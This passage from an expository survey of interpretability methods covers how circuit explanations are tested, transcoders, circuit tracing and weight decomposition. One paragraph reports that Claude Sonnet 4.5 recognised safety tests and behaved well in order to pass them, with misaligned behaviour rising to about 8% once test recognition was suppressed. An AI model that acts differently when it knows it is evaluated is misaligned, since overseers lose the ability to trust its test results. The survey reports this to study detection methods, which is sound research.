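These figures use a fairly complicated description of each neuron. Neuron 29, for example, is active if the formula is true when only $x_1$ and $x_2$ are true, unless it is also true under either of two other assignments. A simpler version without the exceptions predicted the neurons worse, with an error of 30.9% instead of 18.2%, but putting it into the network changed the answer less often, in 0.3% of cases instead of 1.3%. A researcher who looked only at outputs would have preferred the less accurate description of the neurons.

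The results also depended partly on the maps. The map $\alpha$ counts a neuron as active above 0.5, but $\gamma$ writes a value of 2 for an active neuron. Without this amplification, replacing the network's components changed the answer in 24.9% of cases. The interpretation therefore captures which neurons are active better than how strongly they must be active to produce the answer.

### A network that adds on a circle

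The second study re-examined a network with one transformer block that computes $(a+b) \bmod 113$, the remainder after dividing $a+b$ by 113. Nanda and colleagues had worked out its algorithm in 2023:

1. The embedding turns $a$ and $b$ into sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52.
2. The attention layer and the first half of the MLP combine them into $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$.
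3. The rest of the network computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ for every possible answer $c$, adds up the five frequencies and picks the largest total. All five cosines reach 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

The original study had tested single components but not their composition. Palumbo and colleagues found no mismatches on the test data, which puts an upper limit of 0.03% on the error.

This result is weaker than it looks for the second step. That step's values are continuous, so the researchers counted two of them as equal if they had the same effect on everything later, in both the network and the interpretation. When they rounded the values to one decimal place instead, the error on axioms 1 and 2 was 100%. Their original, looser rule makes the internal comparison almost another test of the output, and they acknowledge that it limits what axioms 1 and 2 can validate.

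### How small errors accumulate

Suppose every component passes axiom 2 with an error of at most $\epsilon_0$, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the whole interpretation is right up to component $i$. It is right at the next component if it was right before and that component makes no mistake, so $p_{i+1} \ge p_i - \epsilon_0$. After $i$ components,

$$p_i \ge 1 - i\epsilon_0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p_i \ge (1-\epsilon_0)^i$$

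if the mistakes are independent. With an error of 1% per component, these limits are:

| Number of components | Guaranteed accuracy | Guaranteed accuracy if mistakes are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 97.0% |
| 24 | 76% | 78.6% |
| 100 | 0% | 36.6% |

GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP blocks, so an interpretation that is 99% accurate on each block could be wrong about the final state on up to 24% of inputs. No such limit holds for axioms 3 and 4 without strong extra assumptions, such as every component of the network being invertible.

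Errors in continuous values can grow even faster. If every layer doubles any error in its input, an error of 0.0001 grows to about 0.1 after ten layers. A local test would still show only a tiny error at each layer, because it starts each comparison from the network's true activations.

Errors can also shrink in later steps. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on their 2-SAT interpretation by making the parser replace each clause with a random one 1% of the time. With ten clauses per formula, this corrupted about 9.5% of the parsed formulas. Under Axiom 2, only the parser's error rose. Under Axiom 1, the error on the neurons also rose, from 18.2% to 21.2%, and the error on the final answer rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. Adding the errors of the three components gives an upper limit of 28% on the final error. The actual error was much lower because the last step needs only one sufficiently active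 neuron, so many mistakes about the others don't matter. Scores for single components can therefore make an explanation look either better or worse than it is.

### Choosing where a step begins and ends

All of these tests require the researcher to divide the network into steps, and the division is part of the claim. Palumbo and colleagues, for example, split the second block's MLP in half because its hidden neurons are where the network evaluates the formula. *Architecture Before the Formula* (Rosario Freytes, 2026) describes such choices mathematically. A cut at an internal state separates the process that produced the state from the process that receives it. Merging two steps hides the state between them, so two networks can compute the same function by different steps.

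A formula can be split into steps that the network doesn't perform. For example, $(x+1)^2$ can be computed by squaring $x+1$, or by computing $x^2+2x$ and then adding 1. Under Rosario Freytes's definition, a split supports a claim about how the computation is organised only if the intermediate value is a state of the network.

Describing a step includes describing which components can use its result. The paper constructs two processes that both preserve all the information in their input. After the first, an MLP at the first token and an attention layer can distinguish the same inputs. After the second, the attention layer can access one value that the MLP cannot. "This step keeps the value" is true of both processes, but they differ in what the next step can compute.

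In a standard transformer block, the paper finds that the complete state can lose a distinction between inputs at only two places, where the attention output and the MLP output are added back to the residual stream. Before each addition, the residual stream still carries the original state, including whatever the component discards, so a difference disappears only if the component's output cancels it. For example, states of 3 and 5 become the same if the component adds 2 to the first and 0 to the second. Claims about what information the network has lost can therefore be tied to these two places in each block. A claim about what a single head does needs finer cuts, and the framework provides vocabulary for describing them but no test of whether the claim is true.

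### What a researcher has to write down first

| Test | What the researcher must supply | Largest networks |
|---|---|---|
| Causal scrubbing | a function for each node of the explanation, the matching parts of the network, a dataset | a two-layer language model, with poorer results on the name task |
| Interchange interventions | an algorithm and a place for each variable; training can find the map | language models with billions of parameters |
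| Local test | a function for each step and the matching parts of the network; training can find the maps | worked examples with a few nodes |
| Four axioms | a function for every component, maps in both directions, an input distribution, a rule for when two values are equal | a transformer with two blocks |

The tests that require the most detail have been limited to the smallest networks. Shlegeris described the causal scrubbing results on the name task as "mediocre", and doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy. Palumbo and colleagues sketched how their axioms would apply to the name-task circuit but did not carry out the full test, because the published account leaves out details the axioms require. It does not specify how the network combines several heads that do the same job, or establish whether the S-inhibition heads signal the repeated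 name, its position in the sentence, its distance from another token or some mixture of these.

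## Whether a circuit claim needs an account of every step

The details missing from the published account of the name-task circuit may be a defect in the circuit claim, or the claim may simply be less detailed than the four axioms require. The case for calling them a defect has three premises:

1. A circuit claim is about how a network produces an output, and not only about where the causes of that output lie.
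2. The operations that turn each layer's state into the next determine how the network produces the output.
3. Several sets of operations can fit all the states that a network passes through, and every swap of a whole state.

If all three premises are true, a researcher who makes a circuit claim has to give an operational account of what each layer reads, computes and writes. They also have to test that account, because evidence about whole states cannot confirm it. The invented networks P and Q, for example, go through identical states, but only P computes its output from the entry $a$. There are serious objections to each premise.

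### Claims about where the causes lie

Joshi and colleagues trace the idea that a circuit claim is about "how" to the philosophy of science, where a mechanistic explanation describes how causes produce their effects. In their view, interpretability researchers committed themselves to this kind of explanation when they set out to reverse engineer transformers' computations.

Many definitions of a circuit do not require an account of every step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, defines a circuit as a small subgraph of internal variables whose values are enough to reproduce a behaviour under specified interventions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* defines one as a sparse set of components or connections that recovers much of the model's performance in a stated test. Under either definition, a researcher can find a circuit without knowing what any part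 of it does.

A circuit claim can be legitimate without an account of every step if researchers word it to match their evidence. Patching can support the claim "swapping the outputs of these heads changes which name the model prefers" because it describes an effect. The claim "these heads copy the name" attributes an operation to the heads, so it needs evidence about that operation. Researchers therefore need to give an operational account when they attribute operations, whether or not they call the result a circuit.

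A more radical objection is that finding the operations may not be worth the effort. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that in 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped aiming to reverse engineer whole networks. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are objective tasks chosen to track progress towards a practical goal.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) takes its main example from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's internal states, and the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need to know which layers recognise a test, or how. The paper reports that simple steering of this kind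 worked better than more complex methods.

Treating 8% as closer to the model's real rate still depends on the causal assumption that the vector suppressed recognition of the test without weakening anything else that restrains the model. Subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size would be a reasonable check, and it doesn't require an account of any layer's operations. So the example supports the pragmatists on this point, but controls are still needed.

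The team's experience with sparse autoencoders also supports practical tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the team spent much of 2024 improving how well these networks reconstruct states from a few active features, but could not tell how much a better score mattered. It learned more by testing the practical prediction that classifiers built on the sparse features would perform better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. The post does not claim that ambitious reverse engineering is useless. One reader objected that the most important discoveries rarely come with a practical justification in advance, citing Newton and Darwin.

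A pragmatist can accept Joshi and colleagues' point that success on a test may not carry over to other situations, and respond by choosing a proxy task with changed inputs. The remaining disagreement is mostly about when an operational account is worth the effort. A useful account may still be false, since an edit can work for reasons other than the ones the researcher gives.

### How much detail is enough

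The theory of causal abstraction suggests a different objection, that an algorithm already specifies operations. The equality algorithm, for example, includes a function that computes whether the first pair matches. A researcher who correctly claims that a network implements this algorithm has already described, at one level of detail, how the network reaches its answer.

One can always ask for more detail about how a computation is carried out. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a general method for training networks. Adam is a version of it with a particular schedule for updating the weights, and a working implementation of Adam also needs a particular learning rate. Similarly, someone told that a layer compares two numbers can ask about the neurons, then the matrix multiplications, then the single additions on a chip. If every operation needs an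 account of how the network carries it out, there is no obvious place to stop.

A neural network's weights already fully describe its computation, but nobody can understand that description, so the practical question is which summary of the weights a circuit claim has to provide.

A circuit claim arguably needs an account of only the steps it names. Suppose a researcher claims that a network checks each pair and then compares the two results. The researcher has to show that each intermediate value depends on earlier values in the stated way, and that the answer depends on the two results, but doesn't have to show whether the network compares them by subtracting or by multiplying. If the claim is that certain neurons subtract one result from the other, the weights of those neurons become relevant.

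The intended use of an explanation can justify describing more than the algorithm. Two networks that implement the same algorithm can respond differently to the same training, because training changes the algorithm only by changing the weights. Predicting the effects of further training is therefore a reason to study the weights, while predicting the answer to the next prompt may not be.

This reply makes the demand for an operational account defensible by weakening it. An algorithm with a tested function for every step would satisfy the weaker demand, even if the researcher never looked at a neuron.

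### Differences that ordinary inputs never reveal

The premise about evidence holds for swaps of whole states, but researchers can also swap parts of a state. Copying only the entry $a$ distinguishes P from Q, but it does so by creating the state $(0,1,0)$, which neither network reaches on any input. A sceptic can reply that when two networks behave identically on every input, a difference between them is no reason to reject an explanation.

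The difference matters when the networks or their inputs change. If an engineer edits layer 1 so that it always writes 0 into $a$, P outputs 0 on input 1, but Q still outputs 1. Or suppose that layer 1 writes the smaller of $x$ and 1, which is the same as copying $x$ on the inputs 0 and 1. The networks' outputs then differ on input 2.

| Situation | Output of P | Output of Q |
|---|---|---|
| input 1, nothing changed | 1 | 1 |
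| input 1, layer 1 always writes 0 | 0 | 1 |
| input 2, layer 1 writes the smaller of $x$ and 1 | 1 | 2 |

A claim about the unedited network on the inputs 0 and 1 can ignore the difference if the researcher states this restriction, but a claim that will guide an edit or support a monitor cannot. Someone who monitors $a$ to predict the output of Q is watching a value that the output does not depend on.

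We can also tell P from Q by reading their weights, which does not create an unusual state. In P, the weight from $a$ to the output is 1 and the weight from $x$ is 0, and in Q these weights are reversed. This evidence does not depend on partial swaps, which can mislead by activating dormant pathways. In a language model, though, each weight matrix is used in many unrelated computations, so reading the weights seldom answers the question.

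Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that two sorting algorithms can give the same output by very different methods, but if their memory has to match after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. Comparing states at many layers does rule out many rival explanations, but it doesn't distinguish P from Q, because both keep two copies of the same value. Transformers can easily do the same, because earlier values persist in the residual stream.

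### Features of the data and features of the network

Some critics argue that methods studying one layer's states in isolation may not even find the right variables. Some of the patterns these methods find come from the data.

Suppose the inputs are points $(x,y)$ that always lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats $x$ and $y$ as unrelated numbers. Its states will also lie on a curve. A method that looks for structure in the states will find that curve, although the network's computations don't use it.

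Sparse autoencoders add a difficulty of their own, because they can learn features that look meaningful to a person but that the network doesn't use. Suppose each input is an object that is blue or red and square or circular, and that later layers read colour and shape separately. An autoencoder with room for four features could learn "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", with two active for each object. It could also learn "blue square", "red square", "blue circle" and "red circle", with only one active. Its training rewards having few active features, so it will tend to learn the combinations, none of which is a variable that the later layers use.

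A similar problem arises when several neurons compute something together. If ten neurons jointly approximate $x^2$, the output weights read one direction in the space of their activations, and the other nine dimensions are by-products. The activations alone don't reveal which direction matters, but the output weights do.

Defenders of these methods reply that interventions can show whether the network uses a pattern, so researchers can test a feature after they find it. They add that a wrong grouping may be a minor fault, since it is valuable to know that a network represents colour and shape at all. They also argue that weights alone are not enough, because someone who knows only a classifier's weights needs data to learn what its two classes are.

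The critics answer that the raw activations also contain every concept in some combination, and that finding out from later layers which combination the network uses is the job the decomposition was supposed to do. This objection seems right when researchers present features as the network's own variables, but it is less damaging if the aim is to find out what information is present.

Some researchers who work with states accept the limitation. One who builds circuits from sparse features at a few bottleneck layers conceded that these circuits might, by design, miss how or when the network computes something, but argued that it is still useful to know the important representations and how they change across layers. A claim about where representations are and what they contain is consistent with the demand for an operational account, because it doesn't attribute operations to the layers in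 between.

### Replacement models

A transcoder is a wide network that learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. Each feature reads along one direction, applies a threshold and writes along another, so a trained transcoder is a kind of account of the block's operations. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders did about as well as sparse autoencoders, or better, on sparsity, faithfulness and how easily people could interpret the features.

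Olah writes that he underestimated how big a change it was to move from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder only describes what a state contains, so a poor description is inconvenient but not misleading. A transcoder describes a computation, and such a description can be false even if it predicts the right output, because the network may use a different method.

He demonstrates this with a network that computes the absolute value of each number in its input, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. When one point, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature that fired on $p$ and wrote $p$ as the output. The network has no such feature. Learning it made the transcoder sparser, because $p$ then activated one feature instead of three.

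Suppose the feature computes $p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(p\cdot x-2)$ and no other feature is active. At $p$, the transcoder correctly outputs $(1,1,1)$ on the first three coordinates. At $(0.5,1,1)$, the network outputs $(0.5,1,1)$, but the transcoder outputs $(0.5,0.5,0.5)$. The transcoder's second and third outputs depend on the first input, unlike the network's.

The derivatives of the outputs reveal this error even at $p$ itself, where the outputs agree. Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two sets of derivatives,

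$$\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}}-J_{\mathrm{transcoder}}\rVert_F^2,$$

where each $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. This removed the memorised feature, although some related features remained slightly wrong. He presents the result as preliminary. He also expects that a perfect match would be undesirable in real networks, where neurons that represent several things at once add small, irrelevant terms to the derivatives.

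#### Tracing circuits through a replacement

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied the idea to whole language models at Anthropic. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of every later MLP block. The predicted output of the MLP block at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a^{\ell'},$$

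where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell'$ and $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ holds the directions that they write. Replacing every MLP block with these predictions gives a replacement model.

For an 18-layer model, the largest replacement model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at each token. It chose the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original gets right with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easiest cases. Even so, the replacement often gives a different answer when it runs on its own.

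To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the prediction errors and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. This local replacement model matches the original model's output exactly by construction, so the match is no better as evidence than the perfect recovery score from copying every position of a layer.

The informative tests change something inside both models. Across pairs of features, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. When the researchers perturbed both models in the same way, the changes one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The discrepancies grew considerably from layer to layer, as expected when each step is only approximately right.

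Freezing attention also leaves out part of the computation. In one example, the model reads "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the last three words to its initial, but "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this word mainly changes where later heads attend, an effect the method does not explain. This omission would be serious in the name task, where the S-inhibition heads work by redirecting attention.

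Cross-layer features shorten the average path from input to output to 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for transcoders trained separately on each layer. In a graph for an analogy about capital cities, the single-layer version had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version put them all in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it is wrong about the mechanism if the original model does pass the signal along in stages.

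*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows with a Boolean toy model that this shortening can remove real steps. Suppose a network has inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each 0 or 1. Layer 1 computes whether $a\neq b$ and whether $c\neq d$, and layer 2 answers "yes" if both are true. Only four of the 16 inputs give "yes". A cross-layer transcoder can use one layer-1 feature for each of those four inputs, and each feature can write the answer directly to the output of layer 2. The transcoder is right on all 16 inputs, and it reduces the number of active features in layer 2, which the sparsity penalty rewards. But the intermediate comparisons play no part in how the transcoder produces the answer.

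A partial swap would expose the mistake in the transcoder's graph. The graph predicts that copying the value of "$a\neq b$" from another run will not change the network's answer, but the answer does change whenever the two runs differ in that value and $c\neq d$ is true. Evidence from states can therefore refute an operational account, although it cannot establish one by itself.

### Decomposing the weights

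Parameter decomposition splits the network's own weights into parts, rather than replacing the network with something of a different form, and looks for a split in which each input needs only a few parts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes how the approach developed. Attribution-based parameter decomposition required the parts to be simple, to add up to the original weights, and a few of them to suffice for any one input. Stochastic parameter decomposition reduced the computation this takes by switching off random combinations of parts during training.

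Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took the next step at the interpretability company Goodfire. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as

$$W=\sum_c U_cV_c^\top+\Delta.$$

Each subcomponent $U_cV_c^\top$ reads the state along $V_c$ and writes along $U_c$, and $\Delta$ is a remainder that training keeps small. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, from 0 to 1. The experimenter can switch off any combination of subcomponents with importance 0, each fully or partly, and the output should stay almost the same. The method tests this with random combinations and with an optimiser that searches for the most damaging one.

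Testing every combination of unimportant parts, on or off, is stricter than switching them all off at once. Suppose one part adds 5 to a value and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one changes the value by 5, so both count as important under the stricter test. This test also rules out a decomposition that memorises the training data by using one part for each input. Each part would reproduce the output for its own input when used alone, but the parts would interfere with each other when several were switched on.

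#### What the decomposition found

Braun and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 were ever active, and an average of 205 were in use at each token. Increasing the method's capacity up to fourfold didn't raise the number of active subcomponents, whereas transcoders kept splitting features into narrower ones as they were made larger.

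The reconstruction is still far from complete. Using each subcomponent in proportion to its estimated importance gave a prediction loss of 2.99, which the original model had reached after about 9% of its training, compared with the original's final loss of 2.71. Under standard training, the method needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same accuracy, but that advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both methods on the same objectives.

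Most of the subcomponents in attention layers had weights in several heads. For example, a single pair of subcomponents in layer 1 accounted for much of the tendency to attend to recent tokens, and removing its contribution destroyed this pattern in all the heads that had shown it strongly or moderately. A circuit with heads as its basic parts can therefore split one operation across several of them.

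The clearest result for the argument about operations comes from the sentence "The princess lost her crown". The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Six subcomponents are enough to produce the word. Four carry the information that "princess" is female to the next token, and two respond to "lost" by raising the probability of a pronoun. With only these six switched on, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

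This is an excellent circuit by the usual tests of sufficiency. But when the optimiser chose which of the other subcomponents to leave partly on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A graph more robust to this search needs 150 subcomponents, and the optimiser could still lower its probability to 0.443. The six-part graph includes a real route to the answer, but it wrongly implies that everything else is irrelevant. Among other things, it leaves out whatever suppresses competing words. Braun and colleagues think the same problem affects a large share of published work that searches for sufficient subgraphs.

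The test by optimiser also has a difficulty, because switching off an adversarial mixture of a network's weights leaves a network that nobody trained, much as $(0,1,0)$ is a state that P and Q never reach. Braun and colleagues found that 20 steps of optimisation changed the model's predictions moderately and 320 steps changed them drastically. They don't know how much robustness to require, since too little allows spurious explanations and too much lets the optimiser exploit random interference from parts that the network isn't using. They provisionally suggest requiring robustness to the edits that a researcher might realistically make, which also seems a reasonable rule for partial swaps of states.

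They also do not claim a full operational account. Their graphs record how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a particular prompt, but not the function connecting them, so nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone. Most of what is missing happens at the non-linear steps, where contributions from several subcomponents combine.

The method also takes a lot of compute. The largest models decomposed so far have about 100 million parameters, far fewer than the models that have ready-made sparse autoencoders. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the compute needed by looking only for the parts that process a chosen subset of the data, which may suit claims about a single behaviour.

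Editing a subcomponent's weights directly tests what it does. Braun and colleagues picked a subcomponent that was active on the first character of an emoticon and changed its write direction to favour the letter "o", so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. This worked, with some side effects on other text. They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small adjustment to the weights. With 10 training examples, LoRA had smaller side effects than the edit on the surrounding tokens but larger ones on text in general. With 947 examples, it had smaller side effects on both. The team chose emoticons because few subcomponents seemed to be involved, so this was a favourable case. The edit did confirm the prediction that changing what this subcomponent writes would change what the model predicts.
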